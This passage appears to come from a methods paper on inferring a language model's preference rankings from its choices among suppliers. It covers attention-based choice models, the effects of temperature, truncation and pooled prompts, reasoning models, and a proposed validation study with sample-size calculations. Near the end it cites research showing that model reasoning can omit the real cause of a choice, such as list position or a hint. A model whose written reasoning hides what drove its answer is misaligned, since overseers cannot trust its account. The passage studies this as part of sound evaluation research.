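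The results of Rajput and colleagues' paraphrase experiment pass this test on average. Adding the paraphrase lowered the correct label's probability only slightly, from 65.6% to 64.0%, while the original wrong label fell from 34.4% to 23.6% and the paraphrase received 12.4%. Independent attention reproduces these figures if the correct label ranks first, the paraphrase second and the original wrong label third, with attention probabilities of about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.80, respectively. This is weak support, because three attention probabilities can fit three numbers fairly easily.

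The unrelated news topic is much harder to fit. Under independent attention, an added option lowers the share of a worse one only by being chosen in its place, so it must gain at least the share the worse option loses. The forced-choice formula implies that if the odds shift by s nats, the added option's share must be at least $e^{s}-1$ times that of the worse option. For a shift of 0.20 nats, this is 22%. If the worse label has a share of at least 5%, the news topic should get at least 1.1%, but it got at most 0.1%. These figures are averages over many messages, and independent attention might fit some of the messages, but it seems to describe Jev poorly as a whole.

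The set-weight rule can fit this result, because an option that is almost never chosen can still lead the model to consider one of its rivals. It could also fit Johnson's example, where the share of "very important" falls when another answer is removed, which can't happen under independent attention. But the meaning of an answer on a scale depends partly on the other answers. Without "not at all important", "not very important" becomes the bottom of the scale, and a model might choose it more often for that reason, whatever it pays attention to.

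The published figures don't show whether the set-weight rule would hold under a stricter test. Rajput and colleagues compare menus that always contain both the correct label and its rival, so they don't measure how the added option does against either one alone. Khan and colleagues pair the correct option with every rival, but not the rivals with each other. Neither study reports the effect of removing the same option from several menus, which is the most direct check on whether that option's influence is stable.

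### Holding the rest of the prompt still

The most common remedy is to average over the possible orders of the list. This assumes that position effects cancel out and that the average still describes a single chooser, which may not be true if the model behaves differently in each order. Ten suppliers can be listed in 3.6 million orders, so people use a few random ones or rotate the list so that each option appears once in each position. Teng and colleagues found that rotation roughly halved the amount of probability that shifted among the original options when another was added, from 3.8 to 1.9 percentage points for Gemma and from 4.0 to 1.7 for Qwen. For Laya, Khan and colleagues found that averaging over ten orders raised accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and every confidence interval included zero. Rajput and colleagues balanced the order of the two original labels in every comparison and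 the odds still shifted, so position can explain only part of the menu dependence.

The company could also keep every supplier's slot and replace b's description with "not available", so that c stays in third place and keeps the letter C. This assumes that the assistant treats the placeholder as if nothing were there. That may not hold, since the news topic also had almost no chance of winning and still changed the odds. "Not available" might also suggest that b was popular. The company could compare several neutral wordings, and if a's share depends on which one it uses, the placeholder is affecting the result. Keeping the slots also doesn't correct for an assistant that simply reads down the list, since the order stays the same.

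Randomizing the labels prevents any one supplier from always benefiting from the letter A, but it relies on a label having the same effect on every supplier, and it leaves position effects in place. Kim and colleagues estimated the effects of letters and positions on some products and subtracted them from the log odds of others. With 12 answers per shelf, the products' rank correlation with a reference ranking based on many more images rose from 0.44 to 0.54 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and to 0.52 for GPT-6 Luna. This correction relies on the decoding-noise account's assumption that these effects add to a fixed score for each product. If position works by changing what the assistant notices, a single correction won't be right for every product. Every shelf had 12 products, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same corrections would apply after one is removed.

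A more drastic solution is to stop the options from influencing each other. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Adding labels then changed the ratios between the "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 nats, but choosing the label with the highest probability was 8.7 points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. Teng and colleagues built this separation into their model Prism-1, which scores each option in its own block of text without access to the others. Added options never changed the odds between the original ones, and accuracy was within a point of that of the same models trained to choose from a lettered list.

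This solves one problem but removes what preference recovery is meant to study. Teng and colleagues use a theorem of Luce's to show that a model whose odds never depend on the order of the options or on which others are present must be a softmax over fixed scores. Neither the removal test nor the odds test can find a ranking in such a model. A default such as "none of these" also makes little sense when the model isn't shown the other options. Teng and colleagues list this among the cases that suit their method badly.

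### Letting attention vary within limits

The remaining approach is to let attention change with the menu but restrict how. Monotonic attention and the set-weight rule are two such restrictions. A third, which follows from Manzini and Mariotti's construction, keeps their rule but limits how much the odds of noticing an option can change when another option is added or removed.

Take choices that fit the ranking with a above b without any change in attention. To make the opposite ranking fit as well, the odds of noticing a must rise when b joins the menu by

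$$-\ln\bigl(1-\gamma(b)\bigr)\ \text{nats}$$

In the supplier example this is −ln 0.2, or 1.6 nats, which is the jump from 0.30 to 0.68 in the first table. Attention to b must also fall when a joins the menu, here from 0.80 to 0.56, a drop of 1.1 nats in log-odds. An analyst who is confident that attention never moves by more than half a nat can therefore rule out the ranking with b first. The same limit rules out the reversed ranking whenever the assistant notices the lower-ranked option more than 39% of the time. If it noticed b only 10% of the time and a still 30%, shifts of up to 0.39 nats could reverse the ranking, because attention to b would only have to fall from 0.10 to 0.07. If it noticed each of them only 10% of the time, 0.12 nats would be enough. The order of two rarely noticed options is therefore the least secure, even when a large sample makes it look certain.

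Someone still has to choose the limit. Jev's shifts of 0.20 to 0.52 nats can't be used directly, because they describe the odds between two options, not the odds of noticing one. An experimenter could get a better idea of the right limit by adding a supplier that is plainly worse than all the others, such as a copy of c at a higher price. If attention is stable, the shares of a, b and c should not change. If a's share rises from 30% to 33%, and a is the assistant's first choice, then the odds of noticing a have risen by 0.14 nats. A shift of that size would be too small to reverse the order of a and b, but it could reverse the order of two options that the assistant notices only 10% of the time each.

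## How temperature and pooled prompts change the recovered preference

Even if attention never changes with the menu, the temperature and whether the experimenter pools answers from several prompts can determine which test recovers the assistant's ranking. Changing the temperature can make the removal test fail while the odds test still works, and pooling can do the reverse. Both results are derived here from the definitions, and no experiment has tested them. They assume that each answer is one token and that the probabilities come exactly from softmax, without truncation.

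### Halving the temperature

Softmax makes an option's odds against the default depend only on the gap between their logits, divided by the temperature. If the logits stay the same, moving from temperature 1 to temperature τ therefore raises the odds to the power 1/τ:

$$\frac{p_\tau(x,A)}{p_\tau(d,A)}=\left(\frac{p_1(x,A)}{p_1(d,A)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Suppose that independent attention, with the usual probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, describes the assistant exactly at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 all the odds are squared, which gives these choices in percentages:

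| Menu | a | b | c | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 21.8 | 75.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| {a, b} | 21.3 | 74.1 | – | 4.6 |
| {a, c} | 26.9 | – | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| {b, c} | – | 97.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| {a} | 15.5 | – | – | 84.5 |
| {b} | – | 94.1 | – | 5.9 |
| {c} | – | – | 50 | 50 |

The removal test no longer gives an order, because each supplier seems to take choices from the other. Removing b from the full menu raises a's share from 21.8% to 26.9%, and removing a from {a, b} raises b's share from 74.1% to 94.1%. The odds test still ranks a above b, because adding b to {a} raises a's odds against the default from 0.18 to 4.59, while b's odds against the default are 16 with or without a.

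The odds test works at every temperature, because the new choices always follow a set-weight rule with the original ranking. At temperature 1, the odds of option x are γ(x)/(1 − γ(x)), multiplied by 1/(1 − γ(y)) for each worse option y on the menu. Raise this product to the power 1/τ, write each factor for a worse option as 1 plus a remainder, and multiply out. The result has one term for each consideration set D whose best option is x:

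$$\frac{w_\tau(D)}{w_\tau(\varnothing)}=\left(\frac{\gamma(x)}{1-\gamma(x)}\right)^{1/\tau}\prod_{y\in D,\;y\neq x}\left[\frac{1}{(1-\gamma(y))^{1/\tau}}-1\right]$$

All these weights are positive, as the rule requires, but they change with the temperature. The set {b, c} has 28% of the total weight at temperature 1, 57% at temperature 0.5 and 12% at temperature 2. The network computes the same logits at each temperature, but taking the weights literally would imply that the assistant compares b with c about twice as often at temperature 0.5 as at temperature 1.

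The estimates of attention to single options change too:

| Estimate of attention | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, from its share when alone | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| a, from the square-root formula | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| b, from its share when alone | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| b, from the square-root formula | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| c, from its share when alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
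| c, from the square-root formula | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The two estimates agree only at temperature 1. A one-token chooser with at least two options can satisfy independent attention at at most one temperature. Adding a worse option b to {a} splits the default's share into two parts, in proportions γ(b) and 1 − γ(b). The share of a stays the same only if these proportions still sum to 1 after each is raised to the power 1/τ, which requires τ = 1.

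An experimenter with access to the logits could compute the choices at many temperatures and look for one at which the estimates agree. Agreement found this way would be weaker evidence for independent attention than agreement at a temperature fixed in advance, because the search gives the rule an extra free parameter.

Lowering the temperature also helps the method based on monotonic attention, which recovers no preferences from this assistant at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, a's share falls from 21.3% to 15.5% when b leaves {a, b}, and from 26.9% to 15.5% when c leaves {a, c}. The share of b falls from 97.0% to 94.1% when c leaves {b, c}. These three falls give the preference order a, b, c. With 1,000 answers per menu, each fall is at least three times its standard error. Fixed scores cannot produce such falls at any temperature, so the falls would also count against the simple decoding-noise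 account. At temperature 2 no share falls, so the method again recovers no preferences.

If the choices at temperature 1 follow a set-weight rule without independent attention, the odds test still gives the right order at other temperatures, but the weights may not stay positive. Suppose the best option's odds are 1 when it is alone, 3 beside either of two worse options and 6 beside both. At temperature 2 the odds become 1, 1.73, 1.73 and 2.45, and the set of all three options gets a weight slightly below zero. An analyst could then reject the rule only because the temperature changed.

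### Pooling two prompts

Now suppose that the company samples at temperature 1 but uses two wordings equally often. The assistant ranks a above b under both. With one wording it notices a 30% of the time and b 80%, and with the other it notices a 70% of the time and b 40%. The pooled choices, in percentages, are:

| Menu | a | b | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| {a} | 50 | – | 50 |
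| {b} | – | 60 | 40 |

Here the removal test succeeds, because a stays at 50% without b, while b rises from 34% to 60% without a. The odds test fails because neither supplier's odds against the default stay the same. Adding a raises b's odds from 1.5 to 2.125, and adding b raises a's from 1 to 3.125. Pooling averages the shares across wordings, so a share that is the same on two menus under each wording is also the same on both menus after pooling, but a ratio of shares may differ.

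The pooled choices fit a model that Aguiar (2016) proposed in *Random Categorization and Bounded Rationality* for people who think in categories. The chooser draws a category, which can be any set of options, with a probability that does not depend on the menu. It then removes the options that are not on the menu and picks the best of the rest, or the default if none remain. Kovach and Suleymanov call this constant random attention, because an option has the same chance of being considered on every menu that contains it.

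This is the crossing-off procedure that Brady and Rehbeck argue against, in which, as they put it, the consumer's mood comes before the menu. Pooled prompts resemble this procedure because the experimenter picks a wording without considering which suppliers are on the list.

In the example, the category is {a} in 24% of answers, {b} in 34%, {a, b} in 26% and empty in 16%. These figures follow from the default's shares. For {a, b}, the calculation is 1 − 0.50 − 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.26, where the terms are the default's shares when the menu is empty, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. If attention to each supplier were independent, with the same averages, the category would include both in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of answers. The true figure is lower because the wording that draws attention to one supplier draws it away from the other.

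Aguiar infers that a ranks above b if adding a to at least one menu changes b's choice probability. The model fits when these comparisons contain no cycle and the category probabilities implied by the default's shares are all nonnegative. The category probabilities are then unique, but the ranking may be incomplete, because two options that never share a category don't affect each other's choice probabilities.

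Aguiar's election example shows that pooled totals can be very misleading. All voters rank candidate a first, b second and c third, but each voter chooses only among the candidates they consider. One sixth consider a and b, four sixths consider b and c, and one sixth consider only c. When all three run, b wins with two thirds of the vote. If b withdraws, c's share rises from one sixth to five sixths and a's stays at one sixth, although every voter ranks a above c.

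The removal test works on pooled answers only if each prompt supplies the same proportion of the answers on every menu. Suppose the company discards answers it can't read, and 60% of the usable answers for {a} come from the wording that draws less attention to a. The share of a is then 46% instead of 50%, so b appears to have affected it. The ranking must also be the same under every wording. If the second wording made the assistant rank b first, removing b would raise a's share from 36% to 50%, and removing a would raise b's share from 48% to 60%, so the test couldn't rank them.

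Pooling prompts with different wordings can also produce a cycle in the recovered preference. *Category-dependent preferences and stochastic choice* (Ryan, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely categories, {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. The chooser prefers b to a in the first, c to b in the second and a to c in the third. When only a and b are on the menu, a is chosen one third of the time and b two thirds. Removing b raises a to two thirds, while removing a leaves b unchanged, so the removal test puts b above a. The same test puts c above b and a above c. Pooled prompts could have this effect if one prompt made the assistant compare a and b on price, another b and c on speed, and a third a and c on reliability.

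Both tests fail when the temperature is halved and the two original wordings are pooled. The share of a is 56% when b is available and 50% when it is not, while the odds of b are 7.2 with a available and 1.7 without it. Monotonic attention still gives the right ranking. An average of monotonic attention rules is also monotonic, so the fall in a's share when b is removed shows that a ranks above b. If the experimenter has recorded which prompt produced each answer, the odds test can also be applied to each prompt separately.

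### What truncation removes

Top-p truncation breaks the power relation between temperature and odds, because any option it discards has odds of zero. Buchanan and Foster set the threshold to 1 for this reason. At temperature 1, the threshold of 0.85 used earlier leaves only a and b on the full menu, with 35% and 65%, so odds against the default are undefined. Truncation also removes the default from {a, b}, and the square-root formula then estimates attention to b as 100% instead of 80%.

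The removal test also fails. Removing b from the full menu makes the default reappear and lowers a's share from 35% to 30%, while removing a from {a, b} raises b's share from 65% to 80%. Both shares change, although the underlying probabilities still follow independent attention exactly.

Temperature can change which outcomes truncation removes. On the full menu at temperature 1, a threshold of 0.95 keeps all four outcomes, because the top three have a combined probability of only 93%. At temperature 0.5, a and b alone total 97.6%, so c and the default are removed if the software applies the temperature before the threshold, as is common.

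Turning truncation off reduces accuracy when prompts are long. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports a test of how well models find values hidden in novels of up to one million tokens. At the greatest length and temperature 1, they retrieved 48% of the values without truncation, 59% with top-p and 73% to 78% with three other truncation rules. The paper's explanation is that long contexts make the model less certain, so unlikely tokens lead to wrong answers more often. If the supplier prompt contained hundreds of pages of bids, some of the rare choices of c might be such errors. Reading the token probabilities would measure the rates of those choices without sampling error, but it would not remove the model's uncertainty.

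One of those other rules, top-nσ, sets its cut-off from the spread of the logits, so it keeps the same tokens at every temperature. In the same experiments, accuracy on competition mathematics stayed at about 40% with top-nσ when the temperature rose from 1 to 1.3, but fell to 27% with top-p at a threshold of 0.95. An experimenter who must truncate and wants to compare temperatures would do better with a rule like top-nσ, although it can still remove the default.

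### When the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model writes a text r before it chooses, so its choice probability is an average over all the texts it might have written:

$$p(x,A)=\sum_r P(r\,|\,A)\,P(x\,|\,r,A)$$

Once a text has concluded in favour of b, the logits at the answer token put almost all the probability on b. These logits reflect that text's conclusion, and a different text might have made them favour a just as strongly, so they no longer equal utilities in Buchanan and Foster's sense, even up to scale.

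Lowering the temperature also has no predictable effect on the answer when the assistant writes other text first. Suppose the assistant picks a 40% of the time, always after the same text, and b 60% of the time, after one of three equally likely texts. If all four texts begin with different tokens, halving the temperature squares the probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescales them to sum to 1, so b's share falls from 60% to 43%. If the three texts for b share their first token and diverge later, the first choice is between 0.6 and 0.4, and b's share rises to 69%. The four texts have the same probabilities at temperature 1 in both cases. When the answer is a single token with no text before it, changing the temperature never changes which option is most common.

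Sharpening the distribution over whole texts requires a different sampler. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) uses one that repeatedly revises part of a text, preferably starting where the model was uncertain, and accepts or rejects each revision. With a power of 2, this sampler would give b 43% regardless of how the texts branch. The answer's new odds still aren't the square of its original odds, because several texts can lead to the same answer.

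Published comparisons of temperatures mostly report averages, which barely change. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended settings in any of eleven models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 in four open-weight models on 1,094 questions, and the rate of complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point. Neither result shows that the spread of repeated answers stayed the same. In the one-token example, halving the temperature raises b's share of answers on the full menu from 56% to 76%, but an experimenter who recorded only the most common answer would see no change.

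Reasoning does not eliminate the variation. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was the most consistent model, but it scored lower on consistency (74.0%) than on accuracy (80.3%). Reasoning usually left the choice unchanged in *GYROval*, where answers with and without it matched on 90% to 97% of items. A classifier could predict the choice from the reasoning text with a balanced accuracy of 81%, against 50% for guessing, though it may have done this partly by identifying which question the text was about.

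Resampling is a more direct way to find the point in a text where the choice is settled. The experimenter cuts the text at some point, lets the model continue many times, and records how often each answer follows. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single text is not enough to understand a decision, and finds that inserting edited sentences has small and unstable effects compared with resampling. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the answer probabilities through a text and finds that they can change in quite different ways even in texts with the same final answer and similar levels of uncertainty along the way.

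Some partial texts leave the outcome open. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), about a third of the ambiguous points still led to success only 30% to 60% of the time after eight attempts. These experiments mostly used questions with correct answers, so the proportion could differ for a choice between suppliers.

Pooling describes a reasoning model better than a single softmax does, because each reasoning text can act like a separate prompt. But the experimenter fixes the mix of prompts, while the model writes its reasoning after reading the menu, so removing b may change which texts it writes. If the model now considers c alone in a text where it would have compared b with c, the crossing-off procedure applies and the removal test works. If such texts stop appearing and the others keep their relative frequencies, the set-weight rule applies and the odds test works. An experimenter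 who can read the reasoning could check this by counting how often the model considers c alone before and after b is removed.

Pooling across models can also hide differences. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) put the same graduate economics questions to many models in five waves, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent and models without a reasoning mode slightly more consistent, but neither effect was visible in the pooled data.

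The spread of pooled answers may be unrealistic even when the prompt wording varies. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, asked six models to answer surveys as people with given characteristics and randomly varied the wording between simulated respondents. Some models produced mostly typical combinations of answers and left many real respondents without a close match. More reasoning effort brought some models closer to the human sample, but matching the share of each answer did not ensure realistic combinations. A company that pools answers could likewise get plausible totals for each menu without learning which choices came from the same ranking of suppliers.

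### Which settings an experimenter can control

With an open-weight model, the experimenter can read the logits for a one-token answer once and calculate the choices at any temperature or threshold. Commercial interfaces allow much less. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, the model always sets its own amount of thinking, and the interface returns an error if a request tries to turn thinking off or write the start of the model's answer. Buchanan and Foster wrote the start of the answer to make open-weight models begin with the choice. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to many companies' models, any temperature or top-p value other than the default also returns an error.

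OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* confirms that its service still ignores these settings, so the experimenter doesn't get the warning that an error would give. Someone could request answers at temperatures 0.2 and 1, find the same shares, and conclude that temperature has no effect on the assistant's choices. A short trial run would reveal the problem, because b's share of the full menu would be 96% at temperature 0.2 if the setting worked and the answer were one token.

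OpenAI's models generally accept a temperature setting or a request for token probabilities only with reasoning turned off, and whether it is off by default varies by model. A user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request doesn't mention reasoning, while GPT-5.5 does not. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, though one user obtained some from GPT-5.1. Comparing a run at temperature 0.5 without reasoning to a run at the default temperature with reasoning would change both settings, so a difference in choices could come from either.

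## A study that could test recovery against known preferences

No published study appears to have offered a language model every menu that can be formed from a set of options, with a default available in each. An experimenter could do this in stages, starting with choosers whose preferences and attention are already known. If a method can't recover these, its results for an ordinary model are weak evidence.

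### Cases with a known answer

Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, ran this kind of check on people. Each of 149 participants made 50 choices among goods from a university bookshop. For each choice, software selected which of ten goods to show, using probabilities that Abaluck and Adams fixed in advance. They then analysed the choices as if they did not know which goods were on the screen.

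A standard logit model, which assumes that people consider all ten goods, ranked the best-liked good sixth because the software had rarely shown it. A model with a consideration stage ranked it first and got the order right except for two pairs of neighbouring goods. In the published version (2021), a goodness-of-fit test does not reject the consideration model (p = 0.42) but firmly rejects a flexible model with full consideration.

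The attention estimates were less accurate than the estimated preference order. The software showed five of the goods about 19% of the time on average, but the estimates averaged 13%. All five estimates were too low, and the estimated utilities of the same goods were all too high. A method can therefore get the order roughly right while attributing too much of a good's low sales to inattention.

With a language model, the experimenter can also set the preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model to two chosen risk attitudes, so the options could be five investment portfolios, a to e, whose order is known. The model would need further training to rank "none of these" below all five. The software then hides some portfolios from each prompt and records the default without asking the model if it has hidden them all. Four versions would cover the main accounts:

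| What the software does | What the tests should find |
|---|---|
| Shows each option independently, with a fixed probability | The removal test and the odds test both give the known order, and the attention estimates match the probabilities |
| Draws the set of options to show by fixed weights, so that some tend to appear together | The odds test gives the known order, but the removal test may not |
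| Shows everything, with options that have similar scores | Neither test finds an order |
| Shows everything, and sends each request to one of two models with different preferences | The removal test finds that two options take choices from each other wherever the models disagree |

The last two versions check for false positives. A method that confidently reports an order for them would do the same for an ordinary model that has no order.

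In the first version, suppose the software shows a, b, c, d and e with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the model prefers them in that order. On the full menu, the model should pick them 30%, 56%, 7%, 2.8% and 0.8% of the time, and the default 3.4%. The fine-tuned model will sometimes pick the worse of two options, but this has little effect on the shares if it is rare. On the menu {a, b}, the software shows both options in 24% of prompts. If the model wrongly picks b in 3% of those, a's share drops from 30% to 29.3%. An error rate of 12.5% would lower a's share by three points.

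To keep errors to 3%, neighbouring portfolios should differ in utility by about five points of expected return, because each point became worth about 0.7 logits in Buchanan and Foster's first round of fine-tuning. Their grid is wide enough for five portfolios spaced this far apart under the more risk-averse of the two targets.

Abaluck and Adams admit that their experiment favoured the consideration-set model, because the software hid goods in just the way that model assumes. The study proposed here would favour it in the same way, so success would show that the methods and code work, but not that an ordinary language model leaves options out of its comparison.

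A harder test would use a chooser that has a real consideration stage but wasn't built to fit these theories. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes one called Runoff. It scores each option separately, keeps the smallest group of top options that together hold a fixed share of the probability, and then has the model choose from that group. The experimenter can see the group for each request. Whether an option gets into the group depends on its rivals, so the assumption of independent attention should fail.

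### Every menu, with no hiding

In the next stage, an ordinary model chooses among five suppliers with invented names, and the software hides nothing. The five suppliers make 31 possible menus. Each prompt ends with the default option, "none of these", and says what happens if the model chooses it, for example that the company will ask for new bids next month. This consequence must be the same on every menu, or the default would mean different things on different menus.

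To balance position, the experimenter can rotate the list and its reverse, and put "none of these" first in half of the prompts and last in the other half. That makes 270 prompts for the 31 menus. All prompts use temperature 1, with no truncation and no reasoning. If the weights are public and the answer is one token, the experimenter can read the exact probabilities from one pass through the network per prompt. Otherwise the experimenter must estimate them by sampling.

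Rajput and colleagues provide a good template for the sampling. They fixed their analysis in advance, pinned the model version, shuffled all the requests into a single pass, and repeated the baseline requests at the end to check whether the model had drifted. The calls cost $6.79 in total, though a large model would cost far more, especially with reasoning.

Repeated answers at temperature 0 would add almost no information. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that its three runs at that temperature are not independent samples, because they differ only through server and hardware effects.

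The experimenter then changes one thing at a time:

- **Status quo.** The form lists all five suppliers and arrives with one of them ticked, and each takes a turn.
- **Temperature.** The model answers all 31 menus again at 0.5 and at 2. With public weights, this needs no new answers.
- **Wording.** Three other wordings describe the same suppliers and the same default.

### How many answers it takes

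Suppose a supplier's share is 30% and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of three points at the 5% level. The number of answers needed from each menu is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.3\times 0.7}{0.03^2}\approx 3{,}700$$

That is about 113,000 answers for 31 menus. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a change half as large would require four times as many answers.

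Studies of people rarely come close to this. In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo and colleagues analyse a travel experiment in which 21 participants chose from every menu that can be formed from four options. With 945 choices, 63 from each of the 15 menus, their method could not rule out any of the 24 possible rankings.

Five options also allow 160 comparisons of one option's share with and without another option on the menu. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about eight apparent changes. Dividing the 5% by 160 solves this but raises the number of answers needed per menu from 3,700 to about 9,200. A confidence set for the whole ranking is a better summary because it tests all the inequalities for a ranking together.

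Rare defaults are a bigger problem. If the model picks the default 1% of the time, the standard error after 1,000 answers is about 31% of the true share, and the odds test divides by that share. For an option chosen 30% of the time, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the odds only if they grew about 3.6-fold. With a default share of 10%, a 1.6-fold increase would be roughly enough. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the share, when that share is 1%, takes about 9,900 answers.

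The default usually occurs least often on the longest menus, so the study should collect more answers for these than for the short ones. Aguiar and colleagues did this with people, setting the minimum sample for each menu in proportion to its number of options, counting the default.

Collecting more answers to one prompt does not show what another wording would produce. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) similarly separates variation between training runs, which only more runs can reduce, from noise due to the test items, which a larger test set reduces. Here, 100,000 answers to one wording would give a precise result for that wording, but the experimenter would still have sampled only one wording.

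### Why "unchanged" needs its own test

The removal test puts a above b only if a's share stays the same when b is removed from the menu. Suppose a gets 30% of 1,000 answers with b on the menu and 32% of 1,000 without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of two points to a rise of six. An analyst who took this as "unchanged" would be treating a lack of data as evidence about preference. This mistake would happen more often with smaller samples.

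In an equivalence test, the experimenter chooses a margin in advance, say three points, and assumes that the true change is at least that large, rather than zero, until the data show otherwise. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one against a rise of three points and one against a fall of three. The test passes only if the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between −3 and 3 points. In the example, the interval runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the test fails and the order remains undetermined.

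If a's true share is 30% and does not change, about 4,000 answers per menu give an 80% chance of passing with a three-point margin. A one-point margin would require about 36,000 per menu. At 4,000 answers per menu, one full run takes 124,000 answers. The baseline, two other temperatures and three other wordings make six full runs, or 744,000 answers. The five ticked forms add 20,000, because the status-quo method needs only the full menu with each supplier ticked in turn.

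Rajput and colleagues use both kinds of test and distinguish between them. When they added unrelated questions to a request, the changes in probability passed an equivalence test in all nine conditions. When they added a label similar to the correct one, the average shift in the odds was close to zero, but they describe this only as a failure to find an effect.

A large sample can lead to the opposite mistake, because it can detect a change too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed detectably between the two languages. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, and all twelve models that scored above the floor passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin.

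The margin should therefore depend on what the experimenter wants to exclude. Under independent attention, if b ranked above a, removing b would multiply a's share by 1/(1 − γ(b)). A rise from 30% to 33% corresponds to a γ(b) of about 0.09, so from that starting share, passing with a three-point margin rules out b ranking above a, provided b is considered more than about 9% of the time.

The same margin is much too loose for a rarely chosen option. Option c is chosen 7% of the time, so a rise of three points corresponds to attention of 0.30 to the removed option. Ruling out attention above 0.09 requires a margin of 0.7 points and about 23,000 answers per menu. The study will therefore often be unable to determine the order of the lowest-ranked options.

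### Looking for consideration directly

We can't tell from choice frequencies whether a model overlooks an option or considers it and sometimes rejects it. Evidence from outside the choices would help, and the simplest kind is which options a model names when it isn't given a list. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories and repeated every request 40 times. They drew up the list of competing brands partly from market data, so they could see which ones the models left out.

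Some large brands never appeared. For cordless drills, every answer included DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, and none included Craftsman. The rates for Craftsman and for L.L.Bean, a maker of hiking jackets, rose as the prompts gave more cues:

| Prompt | Craftsman | L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Product category only | 0% | 0% |
| A shopper's needs and budget | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Language from the brand's own marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

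The models clearly had information about both brands, so a lack of it doesn't explain the zeros. A prompt about a weekend hobbyist draws attention to Craftsman, but it also makes Craftsman a better answer than it would be for a professional, so the rise reflects both attention and preference. A cleaner test would add the brand's name to a list without changing the shopper's needs.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using puzzles with several valid solutions, such as finding a time for a meeting. Every model concentrated on one favourite solution. Listing the candidate times or cities in a stated order shifted the answers towards the first valid solution in that order. When the experimenters cued a different solution, the success rate was within ten points of the rate for the favourite in 10 of 15 combinations of model and task. The models could often find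 the other solutions but rarely did so without a cue.

In the supplier study, the experimenter could use real brands in one set of menus and compare each brand's estimated attention probability with how often the model names that brand unprompted. A match would modestly support the estimates, since a model presumably also names brands it rates highly, but a mismatch would not prove them wrong, because the model doesn't need to recall a brand that is already in the prompt.

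The experimenter can turn reasoning on and record which suppliers the model compares in writing for each answer. If the usual supplier example is right, the model chooses a in only 30% of all answers but should choose it every time its reasoning compares a with b. If it chooses a in only a third of those comparisons, inattention cannot explain a's low share. This check needs neither a default nor a formula for attention.

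Its weakness is that the text may not reflect what drove the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models' text disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's reasoning can look faithful but omit key factors, and that how often this happens varies sharply between model families.

An example in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) is close to the supplier case. A model picked the show *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. It picked the show in 30 of 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in 4 of 30 when it was last. The reasoning named the chosen option correctly but left out the main cause of the choice, which was the show's position in the list. A mention is therefore decent evidence that the model considered an option,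 but weak evidence of why the model chose it.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes checking a model's written reasoning by building a new prompt from the factors the reasoning called decisive and seeing whether the answer follows. The experimenter could adapt this test to options that the reasoning never mentions. Suppose c is such an option, and the experimenter halves its price. A model that had considered c and rejected it as too expensive should now start to pick it, while a model that overlooks c should choose as before, unless the low price itself makes it consider c.

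Pointing out the missing option is more direct. After the model picks b without mentioning a, the experimenter asks whether supplier a changes the answer. If the model had overlooked a and ranks it first, it should switch. The same question about c should not make it switch, because c ranks below b. If the model switches equally often after both questions, it is probably treating them as hints. The swap test described earlier works on the same principle but doesn't depend on the reasoning text.

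The experimenter could also put each supplier's details in a separate file and log which files the model opens. The travel experiment in *Attention Overload* suggests that such logs can miss options that were considered. With four options, participants opened no price or travel time in 54% of tasks, yet they took the default in only 4%, because they already knew roughly how the options compared. The model would have little such knowledge of invented suppliers, so an unopened file would be stronger evidence that it had not considered that supplier.

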